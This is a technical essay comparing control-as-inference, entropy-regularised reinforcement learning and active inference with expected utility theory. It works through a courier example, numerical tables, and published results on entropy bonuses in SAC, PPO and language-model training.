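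For a sequence of decisions, Shachter and Peot start with the last one. They find the best choice there, replace the uniform prior with a probability of 1 for that choice, and move to the previous decision. This removes the distortion in the road example, because the courier at the first fork now expects to take the free turning, and the second road is then certain to succeed.

Other likelihoods correspond to other utility functions. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), which stays between 0 and 1 for any reward. In the mountain example, it gives 0.269 for the valley road and 0.250 for the pass, so it slightly favours the safe route. The paper notes that positive rewards don't cause problems for inference with the exponential, and that the exponential makes some calculations with Gaussian distributions exact.

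### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Decision theorists reached a similar encoding in a different way. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) showed that the expected utility of a lottery can be interpreted as the probability that it outperforms an independent lottery. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) showed that Savage's axioms for expected utility also imply choosing the action most likely to meet an uncertain target.

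The equivalence follows from the definition of a cumulative distribution function. Let X be the outcome and T the target, with T independent of X. The probability that the target is no higher than x is F_T(x), the target's cumulative distribution function. Averaging over outcomes gives P(T ≤ X) = E[F_T(X)], which is the expected utility when F_T is the utility function. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) adds that, conversely, any bounded, right-continuous utility function can serve as a target's distribution function. The function must also be increasing, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 leaves preferences unchanged.

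In terms of targets, the courier's encodings describe a customer whose demands the courier does not know in advance. Under the linear encoding, the customer insists on punctuality 10 per cent of the time and otherwise only wants the parcel intact. Under the exponential encoding at τ = 1, this rises to 63 per cent. Taking the pass is then a sensible way to satisfy the customer, because a late parcel would usually be unacceptable.

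The equivalence fails if the target depends on the same events as the outcome. Suppose the customer demands punctuality on half of all days and accepts lateness on the rest. One courier is punctual only on the demanding days and satisfies the customer every time. Another is punctual only on the other days and succeeds half the time. Both are punctual on half of all days, so no utility function over delivery times alone can distinguish them. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* describes the target-based approach as, in a sense, more general than expected utility. LiCalzi uses targets that vary with context to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates expected utility theory.

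### Rewards that add up over time

The exponential encoding has an advantage in problems with many steps because it turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities, which is what inference algorithms compute. Rewards already earned multiply the weight of every remaining option by the same factor, so the agent can ignore them when choosing its next action.

If a designer applies the linear encoding to each step separately, the probability of success no longer depends only on total utility. For example, suppose one plan for two days of deliveries has rescaled utilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. The second plan has the higher total, 1.1 against 1.0, but the probability that both days succeed is 0.18 for the second plan and 0.25 for the first. Conditioning on success every day therefore favours the plan with less total utility.

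To keep the sum of rewards, the designer needs a single success variable for the whole trajectory, with a probability linear in total reward. This requires knowing the lowest and highest possible totals, whereas the exponential needs only an upper bound. Another option is to pick one day at random and count the plan as successful if that day was successful. The probability of success is then the average of the daily utilities, 0.5 for the first plan and 0.55 for the second, which restores the correct order.

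The single success variable can also express risk aversion, which the exponential optimality likelihood cannot. A designer can rescale the utility −exp(−R) to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of success. This probability is a constant minus a product over the steps, so the success variable doesn't split into a separate one for each step.

Shachter and Peot ran into the same difficulty with sums. Their inference algorithm was easy to apply when the total value was a product of non-negative values, one for each step. When the total was a sum, they had to keep a separate variable for each term and define a new operation to combine them.

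## Is the entropy bonus part of the utility function?

The entropy bonus cannot be part of a utility function over outcomes, because it depends on how likely the agent is to choose each action, not on what happens as a result. An agent with the bonus can strictly prefer a coin toss between two routes to either route, which no expected utility maximiser does. More familiar preferences can explain the same random behaviour if we add a penalty for deliberation, private changes in taste or an adversary who alters the rewards.

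### From the bonus to the policy

With the temperature written out, the variational version of control as inference maximises E[r] + τH(π), the expected reward plus τ times the entropy of the policy. Researchers still use this objective, for instance in *FERPO* (2026), a method for continuous actions. A slightly more general form penalises departures from a reference policy π₀. For a single decision, with Q(a) as the expected reward of action a, it is

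Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π‖π₀)

If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n − H(π), so the two objectives differ only by the constant τ log n. To find the best policy, define

V = τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

Substituting these into the objective gives V − τ KL(π‖π*). The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy and V is its score.

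The soft value V approaches the highest Q as the temperature falls towards zero, and the average of Q under π₀ as the temperature rises. When the reference policy is uniform, the policy at low temperatures approaches an even choice among the best actions, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

The courier's expected rewards are −0.1 for the van and −0.4 for the bicycle. At τ = 1 the courier takes the van with odds of exp(0.3) to 1, or 57.4 per cent of the time. This policy has an expected reward of −0.228 and an entropy of 0.682, for a total of 0.454. Always taking the van has no entropy, so its total is only −0.1.

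In problems with several steps, Q also includes the soft value of the next state, which contains the entropy of later choices. An action therefore gains value if it leads to states where the agent can act at random without losing much reward.

### What choices reveal about reward

Multiplying every reward by ten raises the van's share from 57.4 to 95.3 per cent, whereas an expected utility maximiser takes the van every time in both cases.

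Someone who watches the courier for long enough can estimate how often it chooses each action and use those frequencies to compare the actions' values. With a uniform reference policy, the log odds of choosing action a over action b are (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ, which here is log(0.574/0.426) ≈ 0.3. The van's Q-value is therefore higher by 0.3τ. A gap of 0.3 at τ = 1 and a gap of 3 at τ = 10 produce identical behaviour, so the observer can recover only the ratio of reward to temperature from choices alone.

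### Two temperatures in active inference

Active inference models can have two temperatures, one for the preferred distribution (τ) and one for policy selection. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, writes the inverse of τ as β and has the agent take the action with the lowest expected free energy. Many other models select policies randomly, with probability proportional to exp(−γG), where G is the policy's expected free energy and γ, the precision of policy selection, is the inverse of the second temperature.

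If G contains only the expected log-preference, γ and τ affect behaviour only through the ratio γ/τ, and no record of choices can separate them. They come apart once G also rewards information. Suppose, as before, that the bicycle gives clearer observations, worth 0.2 nats. The van's total advantage is then 0.3/τ − 0.2, and its share of the choices is:

| Temperature of preferences | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
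|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| τ = 2 | 48.8% | 37.8% |

As before, doubling τ reverses the ranking, because τ is part of the exchange rate between utility and information. Raising γ only makes the courier more consistent, since γ describes how reliably the agent acts on its ranking and isn't part of that exchange rate.

### Why a utility function cannot contain the bonus

Suppose two roads both lead to an on-time delivery, with a reward of 0. At τ = 1, taking either road for certain scores 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin scores 0.69. Under expected utility, the coin toss would score the average of the two roads, so it could not beat both.

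Describing the outcomes in more detail does not make the bonus part of the utility function. If the utility function also covers which road the courier took, the coin toss still scores the average of two fixed numbers. The bonus has no fixed value for an action, because it adds a reward of −τ log π(a), which grows as the agent takes the action less often. At the best policy, the total rewards are −0.1 + 0.554 = 0.454 for the van and −0.4 + 0.854 = 0.454 for the bicycle. If we treated these totals as fixed rewards, every policy would score 0.454, and a van share of 57.4 per cent would be no better than any other.

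One could make the policy part of the outcome, so that the courier cares about being unpredictable. Some agents do care about this, such as a goalkeeper facing a penalty. But if utility can depend on the agent's own choice probabilities without restriction, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that an agent maximises utility does not explain its behaviour.

### Randomness as a saving in thought

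In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) start from the fact that deciding takes resources. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, rises as probability falls, and adds up over successive steps. As in their 2009 proof about rewards, only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability.

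They motivate the formula with a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −log p. A coin, a door and a train can also each store a binary choice, but moving a train into position takes more energy per unit of information than turning a coin. In the courier's problem, τ corresponds to this energy per unit of information.

As in their 2011 model, changing the default policy π₀ to π incurs a penalty of τ KL(π‖π₀). At τ = 1, raising the courier's probability of choosing the van from 50 to 57.4 per cent incurs a penalty of 0.011 and increases the expected reward by 0.022. Raising it to 100 per cent incurs a penalty of 0.693, which exceeds the 0.15 increase in expected reward.

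This restores an expected utility interpretation if the outcomes include effort. The courier then values deliveries and dislikes thinking, and the mixed policy is attractive only because it takes little thought. Tossing a coin between two fully deliberated plans, one for the van and one for the bicycle, would still require an effort of 0.693, so the courier has no special reason to prefer it.

The description of the agent now needs a default policy and a weight on information as well as a utility function, and both additions are open to question. A courier who has taken the van every day for a year should not need another 0.693 of effort each morning to take it again. This interpretation is plausible for new decisions, but for familiar ones the default policy has to change with experience.

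### Private shocks to utility

Economists often explain seemingly random choices with a random-utility model, in which each option's utility includes a shock that the chooser sees and the observer does not. The courier might have a sore knee one day and dread the traffic the next. Each day the courier takes the vehicle with the higher total utility, Q(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is that day's shock for vehicle a.

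The shocks produce exactly the policy above if they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale τ. The courier takes the van whenever the bicycle's shock exceeds the van's by less than 0.3. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution, so this happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.3/τ)), or 57.4 per cent at τ = 1. Normally distributed shocks would give a similar probability curve but a different formula.

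The entropy bonus is also the amount by which the average shock of the vehicle the courier picks exceeds the average shock overall. This gain is exactly τH(π), or 0.682, and it arises because the courier tends to pick a vehicle on days that suit that vehicle. For the same reason, the expected utility of the best option is, up to an additive constant, τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), the soft value without its reference policy.

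This reading stays closest of the three to expected utility, since every choice maximises the courier's utility. It requires a hidden variable for every action, and in a longer problem the courier must draw fresh shocks at each step without knowing the later ones. The utility function also covers more than deliveries, so an observer who recovers Q/τ from the shares has found only its average part.

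### An adversary who changes the rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, rewrite the penalised objective as a game between the agent and an imagined opponent. The agent chooses its probabilities, and the opponent then subtracts an amount Δr(a) from each action's reward to make the expected total as low as possible. For the KL penalty, the opponent may choose any changes that satisfy

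Σ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The worst permitted change is Δr(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), so the opponent lowers the reward of actions the agent favours and raises the reward of those it neglects. Against the courier's best policy, the opponent lowers the van's reward by 0.139 and raises the bicycle's by 0.161, which leaves both at −0.239. Brekelmans and colleagues connect this equality to the indifference condition of game theory, under which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

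The result also guarantees the courier an expected reward of at least −0.239, whatever permitted change the opponent makes. A courier who always took the van could lose a further 0.693 and end up with −0.793. Choosing randomly hedges against the opponent's changes, as long as the opponent sees the probabilities but not the actual draw.

Whether the objective uses entropy or the KL penalty matters for this reading. With entropy, the constraint has no π₀, so leaving the rewards unchanged gives a sum of n, the number of actions. This exceeds 1 with two or more actions, so the guarantee does not cover the original rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues note that plots in an earlier paper by Eysenbach and Levine seemed to show this, and that a stronger bonus could reduce robustness, but their own analysis with the KL penalty finds the opposite on both points.

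With the adversary, the agent follows max-min expected utility rather than expected utility. It has a set of possible reward functions and judges each policy by the worst of them. Such an agent can strictly prefer mixtures, because mixing protects it against several reward functions at once. This reading adds uncertainty about the reward, which suits an agent that learned its reward function from limited human feedback.

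All three explanations predict the same shares, but their predictions about other choices can differ. For example, a courier might have to follow a free device that picks the van 57.4 per cent of the time and the bicycle otherwise. Under the deliberation explanation, the courier gains slightly because the device saves 0.011 of effort. Under the private-shock explanation, the courier loses 0.682 on average because the device ignores the sore knee. Under the adversary explanation, the courier neither gains nor loses if the opponent cannot see which vehicle the device will pick.

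### Listing the same action twice

With a plain entropy bonus, a courier choosing between two equally good roads takes each half the time. If the designer lists the first road twice, under two names, all three entries get the same probability, so the courier takes the first road two thirds of the time even though the roads haven't changed. This happens at every temperature.

Duplicating the worse option can even make it the more common choice. If the courier owns a red bicycle and an otherwise identical blue one, the odds of cycling rise from 1 : 1.35 to 2 : 1.35, and the probability rises from 42.6 to 59.7 per cent. An expected utility maximiser would ignore the second bicycle.

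The reference policy π₀ can correct this. Giving the two names of the first road a prior probability of one quarter each, and the other road one half, restores the even split. But the designer has to know that both names refer to the same action. Choosing any π₀, even a uniform one, therefore depends on a judgment about which differences between actions count.

The three readings give different grounds for choosing π₀. If the randomness comes from limited thought, π₀ should describe what the agent does by default. If it comes from private shocks, the choice depends on whether the two bicycles have separate shocks. Two names for one road share a single shock, so the model should count them once. If there is an adversary, π₀ determines which changes in reward the agent guards against.

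Levine remarks that assuming a uniform action prior loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. The step is a line of algebra:

π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) = exp((Q(a) + τ log π₀(a))/τ)

Adding τ log π₀(a) to the reward and using a uniform prior gives the same policy. In the example with the two roads, each duplicate entry loses τ log 2 relative to the other road. The new reward reproduces the behaviour, but it no longer measures how good the outcome is, because it depends on the temperature and on how many names the road has. An agent that maximised the new reward without the entropy bonus would always take the road with one name, even though both roads are equally good.

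In longer problems, duplicate actions also affect earlier decisions. Under the plain entropy bonus, a state with n equally good actions has a soft value τ log n higher than a state with one such action, so the agent will accept a lower reward to reach a state with a longer list of actions. A KL penalty against a uniform policy in each state removes this particular advantage.

For continuous actions, the entropy bonus depends on which variable describes the action, much as it can change when a list of discrete actions is lengthened. A uniform distribution over driving speeds is not uniform over journey times, so the same behaviour receives a different bonus depending on whether the action is defined as a speed or a journey time.

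### When the bonus misleads an agent

The number of acceptable actions can matter more than the reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this in a small example where each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

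An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and picks a number close to zero. At τ = 1, the entropy bonus gives the bad state the higher value because its acceptable actions cover an interval ten times as wide. Spreading choices evenly over an interval of length L gives an entropy of log L, so the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad state −1 + log 2 = −0.31. After a discount of 1 per cent for the delay, the values are −0.603 and −0.304. Below a temperature of about 0.87, the good state has the higher value again.

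Zhang and colleagues trained two algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes future entropy in its values, settled in the half that leads to the bad state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), run without a bonus, found the half that leads to the good state. They also prove that a designer can add intermediate states to any problem with continuous actions so that the bonus produces any chosen policy, even the worst one, without changing which policy earns the highest reward. More training cannot fix this, because the misleading policy is optimal for the objective that includes the bonus.

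The same comparison on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds, gave mixed results. SAC did worse than PPO at keeping a fast vehicle on its path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, steering around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. In the wall task, getting closer to the goal earned immediate reward, so PPO moved straight towards it and got stuck. In the hopping task, the bonus led SAC to lean forward riskily, which later brought higher rewards.

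SAC and PPO differ in more than the entropy bonus, so these results alone cannot show that entropy was responsible. Zhang and colleagues also ran two more direct tests. First, they used the same data to estimate the value of each action with and without future entropy when the vehicle was about to leave its path. The estimate favoured steering back without entropy, but steering further away with it. Second, they modified SAC to use the estimate without entropy wherever the two estimates disagreed strongly. This largely corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor, although they do not expect the method to scale to large problems.

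Calling the entropy bonus misleading assumes that reward alone is the goal. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), entropy is often an aid to exploration in PPO but part of the main objective in SAC. SAC solved the small example correctly under its own objective.

### Entropy bonuses in language models

A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, and most of them make no sense at any given point. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an entropy bonus helps in this setting. It used PPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, a number puzzle called Countdown, and answers scored by a model of human preferences. Each task had 7,500 training and 5,000 test examples. The bonus was a separate term in the training loss, so it did not reward the model for reaching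 states with more entropy later.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for mathematics and Countdown, and the average score for preferences. In the last column, the bonus applied only to the smallest set of tokens that together held 99 per cent of the probability.

| Model and task | No bonus | Bonus on all tokens | Bonus on likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 57.04 | 56.64 | 58.28 |
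| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.12 | 63.20 | 66.96 |
| 1.5B, preferences | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.88 |
| 7B, mathematics | 73.52 | 73.66 | 74.27 |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.38 | 72.60 | 75.30 |
| 7B, preferences | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.03 |

The ordinary bonus lowered the result in four of the six cases, though most of these changes are too small to be strong evidence. The restricted bonus raised it in all six. It works like a better π₀ because it no longer treats every token as an equally reasonable default.

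Answer length made a larger difference. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a mild bonus improved results when answers were limited to 512 tokens in mathematics or 32 in Countdown. In mathematics, every bonus strength Huang and colleagues tried worsened results once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. In Countdown, the strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, where almost no answers were correct.

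Huang and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. If the bonus moves a total probability of ε to senseless tokens at each step, an answer of T tokens contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, that probability is 60 per cent for 512 tokens but only 0.03 per cent for 8,192. The calculation assumes that one bad token ruins the answer, which is too strict for a model that can correct its mistakes.

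Other work also finds that the effect of the bonus depends on the setting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without an explicit bonus. It suggests applying the bonus to particular tokens, because entropy is higher where a model plans its next step than where it carries one out. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) studies training with very few examples and finds that a plain bonus often raises entropy until the text becomes incoherent. Methods that held entropy at a moderate level avoided this but performed worse than the paper's method, which controls how entropy changes during training.

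## Does the agent maximise its preferences or match them?

An agent that minimises expected free energy in a world it can fully observe tries to make outcomes match its preferred distribution. If that distribution gives late delivery a probability of 27 per cent, the agent ideally delivers late 27 per cent of the time. No utility function over outcomes can reproduce this ranking of outcome distributions, although the agent's behaviour approaches ordinary reward maximisation as the temperature of its preferred distribution falls towards zero.

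### From information gain to divergence

In its common form, expected free energy is minus the expected log-preference minus the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the state. Before a trip, the courier's uncertainty about the result is the entropy of the forecast, H(Q). If the courier then sees the result itself, no uncertainty remains, so the information gain is H(Q). The expected free energy G is therefore

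G = −E_Q[log P̃] − H(Q) = Σ Q log(Q/P̃) = KL(Q‖P̃)

Da Costa and colleagues reach the same divergence by dropping ambiguity, which is zero when the agent can see the state.

Because log P̃ is u/τ plus a constant, minimising G is the same as maximising E_Q[u] + τH(Q). H(Q) is the entropy of the outcomes, whereas the bonus in control as inference is for random actions. A courier who takes the same vehicle every day can still get the τH(Q) bonus if traffic makes the outcomes unpredictable.

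### A lottery that beats its best prize

For two outcomes with preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the table compares the divergence with the cross-entropy, which ranks actions by expected utility. Lower is better in both columns.

| Chance of the better outcome | Divergence from P̃ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
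| 50% | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0% | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The 80/20 lottery has a perfect divergence score, so it ranks above getting the better outcome for certain. No expected utility maximiser ranks them this way, as with the coin toss between two roads.

The ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which says that an agent who prefers X to Y must also prefer a mixture of X and a third option to the same mixture with Y in place of X. Here the agent prefers the better outcome to the worse one. If a 20 per cent chance of each is combined with an 80 per cent chance of the better outcome, the first mixture gives the better outcome for certain and the second is the 80/20 lottery. The axiom requires the agent to prefer the certain outcome, but the matching agent prefers the lottery.

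It also prefers a 70 per cent chance of the better outcome to a 90 per cent chance, and is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and tossing a fair coin for it. This is stranger than an ordinary taste for risk, because the agent will give up the best outcome for a gamble that cannot win it anything better.

The courier's choice changes too. At τ = 1, the preferred probability of an on-time delivery is 0.73. The van's divergence is 0.088 and the bicycle's is 0.040, so the courier takes the bicycle, even though it is late four times as often as the van. A service that was always on time would have a divergence of 0.313, so it would rank below both.

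### Kuhn's paraglider

Some proponents of active inference claim that it includes expected utility theory as a special case. Kuhn tests this claim with the example of a paraglider who must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. The reward is the height, in kilometres, from which the flight starts.

| | Mountain 1 (1 km) | Mountain 2 (1.5 km) | Chasm (0 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
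| Second path | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both paths have an expected height of 0.6 km and an outcome entropy of 0.673. The active inference agent is therefore indifferent between them when its preferred distribution is proportional to exp(height).

An expected utility maximiser can prefer one path to the other. Kuhn uses the utility function height^c, which makes the agent risk-averse when c is below 1 and risk-seeking when it is above 1. At c = 0.5, the agent prefers the first path, whose expected utility is 0.60 compared with 0.49 for the second. At c = 2, it prefers the second, whose expected utility is 0.90 compared with 0.60 for the first. Kuhn argues that economists have always applied utility functions to rewards in this way, so showing that active inference can maximise expected reward does not show that it subsumes their theory. He makes a similar argument about mazes in which the agent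 must look for a clue.

The indifference depends on how the modeller builds the preferred distribution. If that distribution is proportional to exp(√height), the two paths still have equal entropy, so the active inference agent also prefers the first. Kuhn recognises this solution, but doubts that utility functions specific to each agent fit the physicalist philosophy behind active inference. The doubt is philosophical, since the mathematics allows any finite utilities.

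Adding a cable car to the problem gives stronger evidence against subsumption. Suppose it always takes the paraglider to a ledge at 1.2 km. Leaving out the constant that all options share, the cable car's expected free energy is −1.2, while each path's is −0.6 − 0.673 = −1.273. The agent therefore prefers the first path to the cable car, even though the ledge is higher than anywhere that path can lead. This choice is inconsistent with any utility function that increases with height.

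### A bridge through bounded rationality

Kuhn then asks what would have to happen to an expected utility maximiser to turn it into an active inference agent. His answer uses information-theoretic bounded rationality, the approach in which Ortega and Braun charge a decision-maker for departing from a default. Kuhn applies the charge to the distribution of outcomes that follows an action, where their 2011 model applied it to the choice of action. The derivation runs as follows:

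1. Start with a utility function U(s) and a prior forecast P(s|a) of the state that action a will produce.
2. Limit how far deliberation can move the forecast, by requiring KL(Q‖P) to stay below a fixed number of nats.
3. Replace the limit with a price τ, so that the agent maximises E_Q[U] − τ KL(Q‖P).
4. Solve for the best Q, which is P*(s|a) ∝ P(s|a) exp(U(s)/τ).
5. Treat this solution as the agent's preferred distribution and assume that it is the same for every action, P*(s).
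6. Solve for U and substitute it into the objective. The agent now minimises KL(Q(s|a)‖P*(s)).

Kuhn concludes that the bounded agent and the active inference agent behave identically when states are visible, though their objectives differ by an entropy term when states are hidden.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fifth step, which does not hold in the paraglider problem. At τ = 1, P*(s|a) for the first path is 0.80 for mountain 1 and zero for mountain 2. For the second path, it is zero for mountain 1 and 0.75 for mountain 2, so no single P*(s) can equal P*(s|a) for both paths.

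The same step also introduces the entropy term. If the agent's forecast equals the true odds, Q and P are the same, so the penalty in the third step is zero and the objective is expected utility. Replacing P*(s|a) with a distribution that ignores the action removes this cancellation.

The derivation is exact if the default P is the same for every action. With a uniform default, P* is proportional to exp(U/τ), and the objective becomes E_Q[U] + τH(Q) minus a constant. The objective then penalises the agent for making the future more predictable than a uniform lottery over all outcomes. Penalising predictability is different from assuming that the agent has limited time to think. For example, a climber who takes a well-marked path gets a predictable result with little deliberation, but would still receive the full penalty.

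Kuhn adds that the two agents share the same optimal behaviour only if U is a positive multiple of the reward plus a constant. This condition is not sufficient at a fixed temperature, because doubling every utility halves the weight of entropy relative to utility, and that makes the matching courier switch from the bicycle to the van.

### Four uses of one distribution

Gottwald and Braun compare how different methods use the same desired distribution, using one action with a certain result and one with a random result. They ask whether the agent should match the distribution or merely choose actions that lead to outcomes with a high desired probability. The four methods they compare give the following results for the courier at τ = 1, if in the matching case the courier chooses at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−G).

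| Method | Probability of taking the van |
|---|---|
| Draw a desired outcome, then infer the action | 49.2% |
| Match the desired distribution | 48.8% |
| Condition on success | 55.6% |
| Favour high expected log-preference | 57.4% |

The first two methods favour the bicycle slightly. Gottwald and Braun also group them together, because an early version of active inference from 2013 defined an action's value as minus the divergence between the predicted and desired distributions. The other two methods favour the van because they reward likely success and have no target proportion of failures.

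Later versions of active inference also penalise the average entropy of observations given the state. Gottwald and Braun point out that two actions can then have identical predicted outcomes but very different values. In the example with preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, suppose an action leads to the better outcome 80 per cent of the time. If chance determines the state and the observation reveals it, the action's total penalty is zero, which is better than the 0.22 for an action that guarantees the better outcome. If the state is fixed and the observation is random, the total penalty is 0.50, the entropy of the observation, which is worse than 0.22.

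In the second case, the penalty exactly cancels the entropy term, so the agent ranks such actions by expected utility. Whether it matches or maximises therefore depends on where the modeller places the randomness, even when the outcomes occur equally often. Gottwald and Braun question whether a desired distribution is a good way to state preferences, since control as inference does not need one.

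### Lowering the temperature

As τ falls, the utility term in E_Q[u]/τ + H(Q) grows without limit, but the entropy of n outcomes can never exceed log n. Any difference in expected utility eventually outweighs the entropy. The courier's divergences change as follows:

| τ | P̃(on time) | Guaranteed punctuality | Van | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.002 | 0.254 |
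| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.093 | 0.945 |

The van ranks above the bicycle once the temperature falls below about 0.86, and guaranteed punctuality ranks above the van once it falls below about 0.31. The ranking agrees with expected utility only below about 0.31.

Da Costa and colleagues prove in general that, in the limit of zero temperature, every sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward, the agent chooses among them by the entropy of future states, so matching still plays a small role in breaking ties.

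The limit applies to the agent's choice. Setting τ = 0 in the preferred distribution P̃ would give a different result, because P̃ would then assign lateness zero probability. The van and the bicycle can both be late, so both would have infinite divergence and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

For problems with several decisions, the result depends on how the agent plans. The standard scheme gives each complete sequence of actions a score G and a probability proportional to exp(−G), then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same action. The agent takes the most probable first action. Da Costa and colleagues show that this maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further ahead.

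A fixed sequence cannot respond to what happens on the way. For example, suppose one road takes the courier to a fork with two bridges, exactly one of which is open. Each is equally likely to be open, and the courier can see which one is on reaching the fork. A second road has no fork and offers a 60 per cent chance of a punctual delivery. The sequences "first road, then left" and "first road, then right" each succeed half the time, so at a low temperature the standard scheme selects the second road. A courier who waited to see the bridges before choosing one would take the first road and always be punctual.

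Backward induction solves such problems by starting with the last decision, as Shachter and Peot did, and finding the best action for every state the courier might reach. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of active inference that plans in a similar way. It adds the immediate divergence of an action to the average expected free energy of the next action, assuming that the agent will choose the next action well in whichever state it reaches. To keep the search manageable, it follows only sufficiently probable paths. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, at zero temperature, the recursion coincides with backward induction and so maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

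Their theorems rest on these conditions:

- The sets of states and actions are finite, as is the number of steps.
- The agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward function.
- The preferred distribution is proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the total reward, and τ approaches zero.
- The agent's inference about states is exact. This is automatic when it can see them and know how they change, but not when states are hidden.

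Da Costa and colleagues note that the recursive scheme, as published, does not generally perform exact inference, so its performance in practice depends on how good the approximation is. They still expect it to do much better than the standard scheme in most tasks that call for maximising reward.

The theorems don't guarantee the correct order at a fixed positive temperature, which simulations use. The order is guaranteed to be correct if the difference in expected utility divided by the temperature τ exceeds log n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. When an outcome is a whole trajectory, n grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the temperature may have to be very low to meet this condition.

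### Goals about variety

Matching makes sense if the designer means the probabilities as target frequencies. A security company might want a guard to visit its main warehouse on 80 per cent of nights and a smaller one on the rest. A utility function over a single night's visit cannot express this preference. If the main warehouse has the higher utility, the guard goes there every night, and if the utilities are equal, any split is as good as any other.

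Stating the target as a preferred distribution is not enough to produce the split. Visiting the main warehouse for certain scores 0.22 and visiting the smaller one scores 1.61, so a guard who always takes the action with the lowest score never visits the smaller warehouse. If the guard chooses at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−G), where G is the score, the probabilities are exactly 0.8 and 0.2. Da Costa and colleagues mention this kind of random selection as a way to model random exploration, but their theorems use the action with the lowest score.

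*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) illustrates the difference with a desired distribution that has two peaks. The agent's forecast is made of two bell curves, and the agent can adjust the centre and width of each. Maximising the expected log-preference collapsed the whole forecast into a very narrow spike at the highest point of the desired distribution. Matching instead minimises the divergence between the forecast and the desired distribution, which is lowest when the two are equal, so it preserves both peaks.

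The paper describes matching as keeping the future as broad as possible while attaining one's goals. Millidge compares this to keeping options open, a phrase Da Costa and colleagues also use. But when the agent scores a fixed sequence of actions, the entropy comes only from chance. A junction with ten exits gives the courier ten options, but it adds nothing to the score if each exit leads to a known place. The score does rise, by 2.3 nats, for a road that leads to one of ten places at random, even though the courier cannot choose among them.

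Expected utility can also account for coverage if an outcome is a record of many nights. The company could give the highest utility to any record of ten nights with eight visits to the main warehouse and two to the smaller one. A guard who maximises expected utility would achieve that split every time, whereas a guard who draws each night's destination independently achieves it only 30 per cent of the time. Matching is easier to specify because the company does not have to assign a utility to every possible record. It also suits the company if it wants each night's visit to be unpredictable.

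Matching may not produce variety if the agent compares distributions one night at a time. Da Costa and colleagues describe an approximation that makes long plans easier to evaluate by adding up a separate divergence for each step. Suppose the guard picks one warehouse at random on the first night, with an 80 per cent chance of picking the main one, and goes there on all ten nights. Each night's probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, so the approximation gives a total divergence of zero, although the guard never visits both warehouses. Comparing whole ten-night records gives a divergence of 4.5 nats.

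*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) also takes matching as the goal. It contrasts this with active inference, which it describes as maximising the probability of inputs. The two objectives differ by a conditional entropy of the agent's inputs. The paper notes that a designer can recover expected free energy by including this entropy in the target distribution. The target then depends on the agent's actual behaviour, so it is no longer a fixed description of what the agent wants.

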